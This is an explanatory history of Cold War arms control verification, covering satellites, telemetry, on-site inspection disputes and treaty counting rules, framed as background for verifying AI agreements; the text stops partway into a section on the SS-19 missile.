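# From satellites to inspectors: how Cold War arms control verification changed, and what it suggests for classified AI projects

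## What verification is, and the treaties this history turns on

Arms control verification means judging whether another state is keeping an agreement to limit its weapons. When President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in Moscow on 26 May 1972, both governments intended to verify compliance entirely from outside the other's borders, with satellites, radars and radio receivers. A State Department account, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, mentions "intensive research" into ways of checking an agreement without access to the other side's territory. The Soviet Union did not admit foreign inspectors to its military sites, so the negotiators chose only limits that could be checked without them.

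Sixteen years later, on 1 July 1988, Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley of the US Marine Corps flew to Moscow with the first American inspection team under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections*. Kelley told the Soviet escorts that the team would inspect the missile base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus, and they had nine hours to get everyone there. The inspectors started counting a minute after midnight, Greenwich time, and finished in about eight hours. Kelley and the escort leader then signed a report of what the team had seen, according to the same account.

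People planning agreements on AI study this history because such agreements would raise similar practical questions about how much one state can learn about another's secret programme and what a state reveals by admitting inspectors. An essay in War on the Rocks calls the analogy methodological, not strategic. Some Cold War treaties rested partly on acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and an AI race may offer no such basis for restraint.

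### Monitoring, verification and what they give away

Monitoring is collecting information about what another state is doing, and verification is judging from that information whether the state is keeping an agreement. Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, made the same distinction for the US Congress and included choosing a response in verification.

Suppose a satellite photographs fresh digging near a missile field. Taking the photograph is monitoring. Analysts then compare it with other images and intercepted signals to work out what the hole is for, and political leaders decide whether it breaks the treaty and how to respond. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report, treats the leaders' decision as essentially political, because treaty language can be unclear and the evidence nearly always leaves some doubt. Ifft (2014) writes in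 *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* that the response to violations has probably been the weakest part of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own satellites, radars and signal interception, which it uses to check a treaty without entering the other state's territory. A 1983 State Department definition, quoted in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), covers photographic satellites, aircraft-based radars and optical systems, and antennas at sea and on land for collecting telemetry, the performance data that a missile broadcasts during a test flight. The SALT agreements do not define NTM. *Technology and politics*, a mid-1980s chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that neither side pressed for a definition. American officials did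 not want to discuss their more sensitive methods with Soviet negotiators, and a partial list could have left the unlisted methods without the treaty's protection. Americans who had taken part in the talks thought that the Soviet side did not want to legitimise US listening posts in third countries.

An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign inspectors to a facility. Unlike surveillance from outside the country, it requires a treaty, which also sets the rules for the visit. Some visits happen once, to check an opening inventory or witness the destruction of a missile, while others recur at short notice. Under portal monitoring, inspectors live beside a factory and check what leaves through its exits. The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of Congress, regarded inspections as a supplement to NTM. It reasoned that inspectors at declared bases force a cheating state to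 store and service its illegal missiles at a second, secret set of sites, which satellites might then find.

Monitoring of any kind can reveal collateral information, meaning secrets beyond what the other side needs to judge compliance. For example, SALT II limited a missile's throw-weight, the load it can carry, and an observer needs telemetry to estimate it. SIPRI notes that the same data help in estimating the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit but military planners would want to know. Inspectors inside a base or factory may see much more, and the Office of Technology Assessment put the loss of sensitive information first among the drawbacks of letting them in. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem is the main reason arms control is so rare.

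### Launchers, missiles and warheads

The treaties mostly concern ballistic missiles, which burn their engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coast to their targets. Negotiators sorted the land-based ones by range. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can fly more than 5,500 kilometres, which the SALT II text on the Federation of American Scientists site gives as the shortest distance between the US and Soviet mainlands. The INF Treaty defined intermediate-range missiles as those with ranges of 1,000 to 5,500 kilometres and shorter-range missiles as those with ranges of 500 to 1,000, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *INF Treaty*. The Soviet SS-20, the missile at Rechitsa, was an intermediate-range weapon that could hit any part of Western Europe. Submarines also carried ballistic missiles.

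A launcher holds and fires a missile. It may be a silo (a hardened shaft in the ground), a tube in a submarine, or a mobile launcher such as a heavy truck or railway car. The missile carries one or more warheads, each inside a re-entry vehicle that protects it as it falls through the atmosphere. On a missile with several warheads, a small steerable stage called the bus releases the re-entry vehicles one by one towards separate targets. Specialists call such a missile "MIRVed", after "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles". The SS-20 had three warheads, and under SALT II the Soviet SS-18, a very large ICBM, counted as having ten.

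The silo is the easiest of these objects to count because it is big, takes a long time to dig and stays in one place. During the SALT years nearly every ICBM sat in a silo, so counting silos gave a reasonable estimate of the number of missiles ready to fire. Missile submarines are also hard to hide, and many Soviet ones were in port at any given time.

Not every missile is in a launcher. Factories keep making missiles for tests and replacements, and Lowenthal observed that an outsider can detect raw materials arriving and shifts changing at a plant but cannot learn what the plant makes unless someone sees the product come out. Some silos could also serve more than one missile. The SS-17 and SS-18 rose clear of the silo before firing their engines, which left it usable, but American intelligence agencies disagreed about how fast Soviet crews could reload it.

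Mobile launchers were even harder to count, because states build them so that an enemy cannot find them. Statements attached to the 1972 Interim Agreement show that the American delegation wanted to ban mobile ICBM launchers but dropped the proposal to get an agreement (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972). *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a Heritage Foundation paper hostile to lenient verification, pointed out that the United States used satellites to count the SS-20's canisters and shelters, not its missiles, and that estimates of the spare missiles ranged from one to five per launcher. The paper was advocacy, but its concern was sound. When the INF Treaty took effect in June 1988, the Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles of the banned types and 825 launchers, and the United States declared 846 missiles and 289 launchers, according to the Federation of American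 Scientists. With more than two missiles per launcher on the Soviet side and nearly three on the American, a treaty that counted only launchers would have missed most of the missiles.

Warheads are harder to count because they are small and no satellite can see through a silo door and a nose cone. Radars can follow a test flight and observe the bus releasing its re-entry vehicles, but this shows what a type of missile can carry, not what a particular missile is carrying. The SALT II negotiators therefore agreed on a counting rule, under which each missile of a tested type counted as having the largest number of warheads seen in its tests. The rule avoids inspections but can overstate the number of warheads deployed. Lowenthal worked out its effect on the Minuteman III, an American ICBM. The United States had 550 of them with a reported three warheads each, or 1,650 warheads, but it had tested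 the missile with seven, so a strict rule would have counted 3,850. Only physical inspection could establish the real figure, and Lowenthal doubted that the Soviet Union, or perhaps the United States, would accept that. Warheads in storage are harder still to verify, and Ifft wrote in 2014 that no agreement had ever constrained them.

### Six treaties

The limits governments chose depended a good deal on what they could count. Lowenthal read SALT I's limits on launchers as partly reflecting what monitoring could and could not do. The INF Treaty avoided much of the counting problem by abolishing whole classes of missile. The Office of Technology Assessment thought bans simpler to monitor than ceilings because a total ban leaves no lawful bases or repair shops where an illegal missile could pass for a legal one. START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, went back to ceilings, this time on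 warheads as well as the missiles and bombers that carry them, and needed far more inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991) lists twelve types of on-site inspection and exhibition.

| Treaty | What it limited | How each side checked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear explosions everywhere except underground | NTM only | Congressional Research Service |
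| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | No new fixed ICBM launchers; at most 710 American and 950 Soviet submarine launchers | NTM, with a pledge not to interfere or conceal | Federation of American Scientists |
| SALT II (1979, never ratified by the US) | 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including at most 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles | NTM, counting rules, limits on encrypting telemetry | Lowenthal |
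| INF (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | NTM, data exchange, inspections until 2001, portal monitoring at one site in each country | NTI |
| START (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | NTM, open telemetry, data exchange, inspections, monitoring at assembly plants for mobile ICBMs | Office of Technology Assessment; Federation of American Scientists |
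| New START (2010) | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers, and their launchers | NTM, data exchange, up to 18 inspections a year, some telemetry | Ifft; Congressional Research Service |

SALT I also included the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles and relied on NTM in the same way. START's figure of 6,000 warheads is based on the treaty's own counting rules. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it carried, so the two sides could lawfully deploy several thousand more weapons. New START later set a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

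The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allowed inspection well before 1987, but in places where neither power was supposed to have any weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that such visits would reveal nothing about military forces unless someone had already broken the treaty. Inspections for underground nuclear tests would have required entering Soviet and American territory. The two governments could not agree on the number of inspections, which was one reason the 1963 test ban left those tests out.

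### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

Specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it suggests a certainty that nobody can reach. They spoke of levels of confidence, which Lowenthal lists from high to very low. American administrations still had to tell the Senate how much confidence was enough, and used two words for that standard.

In the 1970s, the United States considered verification "adequate" if it had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and cancel out the advantage. Milburn and Watman (1979), in *SALT II*, a paper for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, put this in terms of deterrence, saying that the chance of timely discovery had to be high enough to deter the other side from a significant violation. They calculated that if a new weapon has to pass through development, testing, production and deployment, and observers have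 an even chance of noticing it at each stage, the chance that it escapes notice at all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. This assumes that the four chances are independent. A government that hides one stage well has probably learned how to hide the next, so the true figure could be a good deal higher. Verification could also stop being adequate. The New York Times reported in April 1979 that, after the United States lost two listening posts in Iran, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said it would need about a year to regain the ability "to verify adequately".

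The Reagan administration replaced the word with "effective". Its officials believed that the Soviet Union would violate treaties even when doing so brought no military advantage, and that ignoring these violations would harm the United States politically. Effective verification therefore also meant detecting lesser violations to which Washington might want to respond politically. Dewey understood the change more concretely, as a new emphasis on on-site inspection.

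It is unclear how much the standards differed in practice. The Congressional Research Service found them quite similar once officials had to defend a treaty. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for Reagan, told senators in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not keep a militarily meaningful force without the United States detecting some sign of it. A supporter of SALT II might have said much the same. The stricter wording also did not address the concern of critics who thought Washington would do nothing about a violation even after detecting it.

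The size of the arsenals probably mattered more than the choice of word. Some analysts of the SALT years had argued that both forces were so large that any cheating small enough to go unnoticed would be too small to matter. Lowenthal saw that this argument weakens as forces shrink. Fifty hidden missiles with ten warheads each would add 5 per cent to a force of 10,000 warheads, but 10 per cent to a force of 5,000. A government that kept to the "adequate" standard of the 1970s would still have needed closer monitoring as warhead numbers fell.

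## Why the Soviet Union refused inspectors

The argument over inspectors began in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. It would own or manage the mines and plants that could supply a bomb programme, and its inspectors could search any country for secret ones. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

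The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban on the weapons first and controls afterwards. This would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any, while Baruch's plan would have had the Soviet Union admit inspectors and stop its own bomb programme when the United States still had bombs. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan that December, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, and it was never adopted.

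At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies," under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviet government refused, saying the flights would be used for spying (Coe and Vaynman, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, 2019). A year later the United States began flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission.

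*The Faces of Verification* (Perry 1977), a paper by a Rand Corporation analyst, described the same exchange recurring from 1946 to 1970. The United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union "usually but not invariably" replied that inspection before general and complete disarmament, meaning the abolition of nearly all armed forces, was an excuse for espionage.

### Telling a test from an earthquake

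The two governments came closest to a compromise in talks on banning nuclear tests. Between 1953 and 1958 they and Britain exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, and public alarm over the fallout pushed all three towards a ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects the American documents on the negotiations that followed.

Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out how to monitor a nuclear test ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Their report did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send inspectors.

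Underground tests were the hardest to identify because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every seismograph should be away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, which pushes the ground towards some stations and pulls it away from others. Seismologists could see this difference when the signal was strong, but in a weak signal background noise hid the first movement, and they could not tell whether the event was a test or an earthquake.

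Air Force analysts then studied data from Hardtack II, a series of underground tests in 1958, and concluded that weak events were harder to identify, and small Soviet earthquakes much more common, than the experts had thought. When the United States presented these findings in January 1959, the Soviet delegation called them a diversion and refused to reopen the experts' report. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had expected the Soviets to see this as a breach of faith. Burr and Montford report that the estimate of small Soviet earthquakes was much too high. Soviet scientists had rightly challenged it, but the Air Force work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the mistake.

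Only a visit could settle a doubtful case. Seismographs could locate an event only approximately, so a team would have had to search a hundred square kilometres or more for fresh digging, drilling equipment or sunken ground. Conclusive proof required drilling down to the radioactive debris. The Soviet Union at first wanted a veto over each visit, and wanted the host country to supply most of the staff at the control posts. In May 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested that the governments agree on a fixed number of visits a year instead of voting on each one. He thought the number need not be large, since the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect".

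### Three inspections or seven

At a meeting in June 1959, American officials discussed a quota of 100 inspections a year. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, thought even this slightly too few. By the early 1960s the usual American figure was 20, because officials thought inspectors should sample a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three, but in late 1961 it withdrew the offer and insisted that each side rely on its own instruments.

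Khrushchev returned to two or three inspections in December 1962. In a reply released in January 1963, Kennedy welcomed his acceptance of inspection in principle. By the spring, the United States had lowered its demand to seven, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work.

Twenty visits to cover a fifth of the unidentified events implies about 100 such events a year. Suppose the Soviet Union hid ten tests among 100 events and the inspectors chose sites at random. Seven visits would have had about a 53 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits about 27 per cent. For a single hidden test, the chances were 7 and 3 per cent. Inspectors would probably have done better, because intelligence could direct them to suspicious sites and the estimate of 100 rested on the inflated earthquake count.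 A Soviet leader might have risked one secret test under either quota, but a long series would have been dangerous under both. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the War on the Rocks essay on AI, calls the two quotas political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept, and the arithmetic supports this.

The two sides also disagreed about whether to settle the number of inspections or the procedures first. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that they could not agree on a number until they knew what inspectors would be allowed to do, whereas he wanted to fix the quota first and settle the procedures later. They raised neutral countries' suggestion of a quota covering several years, which inspectors could draw on more flexibly. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in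 the Soviet Union* (1963), which carried the letter, came with separate instructions for the ambassador. If the question arose, he was to say that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four inspections. Someone in Moscow had evidently thought it would, in which case Khrushchev would have believed he was accepting an American offer and then seen the Americans ask for more inspections.

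### Why the treaty left out underground tests

Khrushchev withdrew the offer on 15 July 1963, when the American envoy Averell Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham came to the Kremlin. He would no longer accept any inspections, though he would still allow "black boxes", automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev, when assured that the United States did not intend to spy, said this reminded him of a cat that promised to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

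Khrushchev offered to ban nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could monitor the other from outside its territory. The United States had proposed the same ban the year before, and it signed the treaty with Britain and the Soviet Union on 5 August 1963.

The dispute over inspection was probably not the only reason the treaty left out underground tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, believed that only a vigorous testing programme could keep the United States ahead, and their opposition could have led the Senate to reject a complete ban. Edward Teller, a leading weapons physicist, argued that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity. The effect is real, but scientists disagreed about whether anyone could use it in practice. Khrushchev, a former miner, thought it impossible. An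 agreement on five inspections would still have faced opponents who wanted to keep testing no matter what the inspectors could do. Once the treaty was in force, both countries moved their tests underground and continued to develop weapons.

### Testing the Soviet reasons

Few records of internal Soviet discussions are available, so the evidence comes mainly from what Khrushchev told foreigners, from his memoirs and from American assessments.

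Khrushchev most often cited espionage as his reason for refusing inspectors. In July 1961 he told John McCloy, Kennedy's adviser on disarmament, that inspection groups roaming the country would give the American military what it had long sought through overflight proposals and the U-2. The Soviet record of their talk, the Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), shows that he did not trust neutral inspectors either. The United Nations operation in the Congo had convinced him that Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld served Western interests. He would accept only a "troika" of three administrators, drawn from the Western, Soviet and neutral camps.

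American documents suggest that the Soviet fear of espionage was reasonable. Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. A secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, concluded that access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets and help the United States strike Soviet forces first. Soviet planners had good reason to worry about this while their missiles were few and in known places.

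Khrushchev had been willing to accept two or three visits a year. At the July 1963 meeting where he withdrew that offer, he proposed admitting Western inspectors to railway junctions, ports, airfields and main roads to guard against surprise attack, but he refused when Harriman asked about missile bases. He seems to have cared a good deal about where inspectors went and who controlled them. It is hard to see how four more visits a year to the sites of possible earthquakes would have exposed the missile force, unless he expected the teams to use their searches as cover for spying.

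Soviet diplomats also complained that inspection before disarmament was one-sided. In a disarmament proposal submitted to the United Nations in 1959, Moscow acknowledged that foreign inspectors would need access to military sites, but warned that a rival could use what they learned while the weapons still existed. It proposed increasing inspection in step with disarmament. The United States later offered a similar plan to open each country to inspection one zone at a time. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a conversation in July 1962 records the American ambassador telling Khrushchev that the plan was a serious attempt to address Soviet concerns about secrecy, but Khrushchev kept bringing up the U-2 spy plane.

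There was a good deal of truth in this complaint. *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (Shearer 1985), a study by an American Air Force colonel, pointed out that Soviet analysts could follow American weapons programmes through congressional hearings, Pentagon reports and magazines such as *Aviation Week*. The right to inspect the other side was therefore worth less to Moscow than to Washington. It still had some value to Moscow. In the mid-1960s, during talks on freezing missile numbers, Soviet negotiators themselves proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them.

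Khrushchev gave a different reason in his memoirs, writing that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had told McCloy the opposite in 1961, boasting of a 100-megaton bomb and saying that the balance of power had shifted in Soviet favour. Two months later American intelligence, which by then had satellite photographs, cut its estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union might well have wanted to hide how few missiles it had. The memoirs are a late source and may be self-serving, but this passage is easier to believe because Khrushchev was admitting to a bluff.

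Weakness cannot explain the Soviet Union's later refusal of inspectors. By 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States, so it had less weakness to conceal, and satellites had photographed most of its silos, so the United States already had much of the targeting information. Yet that year, according to Perry, Moscow flatly rejected on-site inspection in the SALT talks.

The habits of a closed state may explain some of the remaining resistance. The 1963 American paper ranked these second among Soviet concerns, after military exposure, and argued that the leadership fundamentally objected to any authority on Soviet territory that it did not control. Coe and Vaynman give habit and ideology less weight, and point out that Moscow accepted inspection in Antarctica in 1959. But Antarctica is weak evidence of what Soviet leaders would tolerate at home, and the talks of the later 1970s are a better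 test.

### What Washington feared

American intelligence had worried about foreign inspectors before most of these proposals existed. In 1951 it studied a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to declare all their forces and weapons, including atomic ones, and check each other's figures. The CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* was based on the conviction that the Soviet Union would join in bad faith. It predicted that the United States would learn more at first, because the Soviet Union already knew far more about the United States than the United States knew about it. The advantage could pass to Moscow as inspection moved on to more sensitive subjects.

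The CIA therefore wanted to limit U.S. inspectors to verifying the numbers, types and sizes of weapons, without examining technical specifications or performance data. It also wanted to exclude sensitive research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons. Because Soviet inspectors would have the same rights, the agency accepted that these limits would reduce what the United States learned. It was particularly worried about atomic research, where it judged that the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection.

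These worries lasted into the 1960s. During the talks on a missile freeze, American officials noted that inspecting re-entry vehicles might reveal secrets about warheads and the devices that helped them get past defences. They decided that letting Soviet inspectors into the relevant factories was not in the American interest, even though they could not verify the limit without such visits. The United States kept calling for inspection in public. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that it sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse and take the blame. Because the Soviet Union refused, it is unclear how much inspection the United States would have accepted.

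### The exceptions

The Soviet Union first offered to allow inspection on its own side of the Cold War border to guard against surprise attack. According to Perry, Soviet delegates at a conference in Geneva in late 1958 proposed aerial reconnaissance and observation posts along the line between East and West. Like the posts Khrushchev described to Harriman five years later, these would have detected troops gathering but would not have covered missile bases.

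A 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions went further on paper. The Soviet Union used these explosions for jobs like digging reservoirs and stimulating oil fields. When a state set off several charges together, distant seismographs could not measure each one, so the treaty gave the other side the right to send observers with measuring equipment whenever the combined yield exceeded 150 kilotons. No observers went to a Soviet site under the treaty in the 1970s, because it did not come into force until 1990, and the Soviet Union could avoid visits by keeping its explosions smaller. Still, Soviet negotiators had agreed to allow foreign technicians at a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, on terms they could plan for.

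When test ban talks resumed in 1977, negotiators returned to the problem of 1963. Over the next three years the Soviet Union agreed to accept sealed seismic stations on its territory and on-site inspection in principle. A party with evidence of a secret test could ask to inspect the site, and the other party could refuse if it gave its reasons. Soviet negotiators had long objected that compulsory visits would collect information "not relevant to the purpose of verification" (quoted in Coe and Vaynman). American critics argued that a government with something to hide would refuse, while supporters thought an unexplained refusal would be damaging evidence. The talks adjourned in November 1980 without a treaty, and the Reagan administration did not resume them.

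## How satellites and intercepted signals verified SALT, and what they missed

The SALT negotiators avoided the quarrel over inspectors by doing without them. By 1965 some American arms control officials had concluded that the United States could check limits on missile launchers from outside Soviet territory. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, publicly suggested that the country rely on "our own unilateral capability". Washington was privately ready to do so after July 1968, according to Perry. It kept asking for inspections until Moscow flatly refused in 1970, but it no longer required them to sign an agreement.

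Satellite photographs explain much of this change. The first successful American photographic satellite flew in August 1960. In 1968, four years after a proposed freeze on missile numbers had failed, an American intelligence report stated flatly that the Soviet Union had started no new ICBM complexes in the past year. The analysts were confident because they believed satellites would have photographed any new complex, according to *Arms control and satellites*, a Space Review history drawn from declassified files.

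### The bargain in Article XII

Article XII of the ABM Treaty requires each side to use its own national technical means to check compliance, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". It bars each side from interfering with the other's means when they are used in that manner, and from deliberately concealing things in a way that impedes verification. The ban on concealment does not require either side to change its existing building and overhaul practices. Article V of the Interim Agreement has the same wording apart from the name of the agreement, and the negotiators used it again in SALT II.

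Each government therefore legally protected the other's spying. The Soviet Union could not lawfully disable an American satellite that was counting its silos, or stretch a roof over a silo to block the satellite's camera. It gained the same protection for its own satellites, which its delegation had made clear it wanted. The exemption for existing practices was a weakness, because a state that had always done certain work under cover could continue doing so. Perry reported that American officials soon thought the Soviet Union was taking unfair advantage of the exemption.

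The protection was also narrow. William Harris, in *Breakout*, a secret Rand Corporation draft from about 1976, pointed out that it covered only the checking of each agreement's own provisions. A satellite was protected while it counted silos, but arguably not when it gathered targets for a war plan. A state could also lawfully hide anything the agreements did not limit, such as work on more accurate warheads. Nobody had settled what the "principles of international law" allowed. Soviet writers had distinguished lawful observation from unlawful espionage since 1960 without saying where the line was. Harris asked how sharp a photograph had to be before it became espionage. The best American pictures showed details about half a foot across, and American intelligence estimated that the best Soviet ones showed details three feet across.

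A Soviet lawyer might have made these arguments, but there is little sign that Moscow intended to act on them. The same draft acknowledged that both countries' photographic satellites had operated unimpeded for about 14 years. In July 1963, the month he withdrew his offer of inspections, Khrushchev had suggested to the Belgian foreign minister that satellites could do the inspectors' job.

In December 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss doubts about compliance. Their officials normally held two sessions a year, where they could ask about ambiguous activity, complain of interference with their satellites, and agree on procedures for dismantling weapons. Lowenthal stressed that the commission was not a court. It gave no verdicts, so a complaint led to a negotiation, and the complaining side might not get the result it wanted.

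Milburn and Watman, in *SALT II*, saw value in questioning Soviet officials because the way they answered was itself evidence. The United States could be more confident if they were forthcoming and look harder if they were evasive. But Perry noted that to stop a violation, the United States had to disclose that it knew about it, which might help the Soviet Union work out how it knew.

### Satellites that officials could not mention

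Neither government publicly discussed the satellites that the agreements protected. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the American ones, did not want officials to confirm even that they existed. This secrecy was awkward when the administration had to persuade Congress that it could verify a treaty. In May 1969 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite system for verification alone. If a secret satellite found a violation, the United States could challenge the violation using pictures from the open system. The government did not take up the idea. President Jimmy Carter first publicly acknowledged American photography from space in October 1978.

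Secrecy also complicated the drafting. American officials worried that the Soviet Union might later object to the satellites or to listening posts in third countries. They planned to read a statement into the record that Article XII required no change in current practices, and the Soviet delegation agreed to stay silent. In February 1972, however, the delegation indicated that it would reply that no such statement was needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, while the CIA and the State Department wanted no formal statement at all. The article's wording left the question open.

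The people who knew the satellites best were less confident in them than the negotiators were. The Space Review quotes an NRO officer on the need to "temper the optimism which all parties seem to evidence". Another complained that other agencies were describing the NRO's capabilities on its behalf. Some of the optimism depended on a satellite that had not yet flown. The American proposals of 1969 assumed that the new satellite, HEXAGON, would photograph large areas in detail. The Nixon administration cancelled it that spring to save money, then reversed the decision after the CIA showed that the SALT proposals depended on its pictures. The first HEXAGON was launched in June 1971, less than a year before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT agreements.

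### Counting silos and submarines

Analysts counted silos by searching widely first and then looking closely. In the 1960s CORONA satellites covered large areas at low resolution, enough to pick out buildings, submarines and aircraft. GAMBIT satellites then took detailed pictures of a few places. Both dropped their film to earth in capsules, so several days could pass before anyone saw it. HEXAGON was meant to combine CORONA's coverage with GAMBIT's detail. By the late 1970s the KH-11 satellite could send its pictures down electronically.

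Silos take so long to dig that a new missile field is hard to hide from satellites. Both SALT agreements also banned new fixed ICBM launchers, so analysts could identify a violation by finding a single new silo, without keeping a perfect running total.

Clouds, darkness and equipment failures caused gaps in coverage, and Perry complained that published estimates of what satellites could do gave these too little weight. The gaps matter much less for a silo, which later passes can still photograph, than for a truck that may have driven away by then. If clouds hid a site on half of all passes, and the weather on each pass was independent, ten passes would miss a silo there about once in a thousand times.

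Missile submarines could be counted for similar reasons. The Soviets built them at a few known shipyards, and in the open after SALT I, according to Milburn and Watman. Even a submarine built in secret would eventually have had to leave the yard.

Each side also needed to see that the other's old launchers were gone. Lowenthal describes the procedures only in general terms because the details were classified. For a silo, crews removed the cables, cut the power, blew up the structure and filled the hole with dirt. For a submarine, they could destroy the whole vessel or cut out the section with the missile tubes and weld the rest of the hull back together.

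SALT II extended the same approach to aircraft. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev bombers serving as tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight, and did not want them counted as bombers. The agreed statements printed with the State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) gave it six months after the treaty took effect to alter the tankers so that satellites could see they were unable to do a bomber's job. The term for these changes was "functionally related observable differences", which excluded cosmetic changes such as new paint.

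### Reading a missile test

Photographs of a silo show little about the missile inside, so the United States studied Soviet missiles by watching their test flights. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told senators in 1979 that a new weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before its owner could rely on it, and that the United States could monitor enough of them. The Soviet Union tested its ICBMs from two main ranges, Tyuratam and Plesetsk, firing them towards the Kamchatka peninsula or the Pacific.

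Infrared sensors on early-warning satellites detected the hot exhaust at launch. Radars in Turkey and Iran tracked missiles from the southern ranges as they climbed. Other radars, on Shemya in the Aleutian Islands and on ships and aircraft, tracked the re-entry vehicles as they descended. Analysts worked out a missile's range from its flight path, and used its acceleration and the strength and pattern of its radar echo to help identify its type. A new missile produced an echo they had not seen before.

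A missile's telemetry included its acceleration and its rate of fuel use. American ground stations, ships and aircraft recorded these readings, as did RHYOLITE, a satellite first launched in 1970. Analysts used the readings to work out throw-weight, which SALT II defined as the combined weight of the re-entry vehicles, the bus that releases them, and any decoys.

An engine's thrust is the mass of fuel it burns each second multiplied by the speed of the exhaust, and the missile's mass is the thrust divided by the acceleration the engine produces. Suppose a final stage burns 100 kilograms of fuel a second and expels it at 3,000 metres a second, producing 300,000 newtons of thrust. If the missile's accelerometer reads 50 metres per second squared just before the engine stops, the mass still in flight is 300,000 ÷ 50, or 6,000 kilograms. If the empty stage weighs 2,000 kilograms, the throw-weight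 is about 4,000 kilograms.

Errors in the inputs carry through to the result. If the analysts overestimated the exhaust speed by 5 per cent, they would get a total mass of 6,300 kilograms and a throw-weight of 4,300 kilograms, the latter 7.5 per cent too high. SALT II treated a missile as a new type if its throw-weight differed from an existing missile's by more than 5 per cent, so an error of this size could matter. It would matter less if the analysts made the same error for both missiles. They also had many tests to compare, and radar data to check the telemetry against.

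Counting warheads in a test was easier than measuring throw-weight, because radars near the impact area could detect each re-entry vehicle separately as it fell. But a government could still rehearse extra releases by turning the bus, the stage that releases the re-entry vehicles, without releasing anything, so the SALT II negotiators agreed to count every such manoeuvre towards a missile's limit. The Soviet Union reportedly tested the SS-18 in a way that would allow it to release 14 re-entry vehicles, though the treaty limited the missile to ten.

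### From test flights to a counting rule

The Soviet SS-19 shows how test data became a treaty rule. It carried a single re-entry vehicle in some tests and released up to six towards separate targets in others. Perry called the ability of national technical means to tell such versions apart after deployment "nonexistent".

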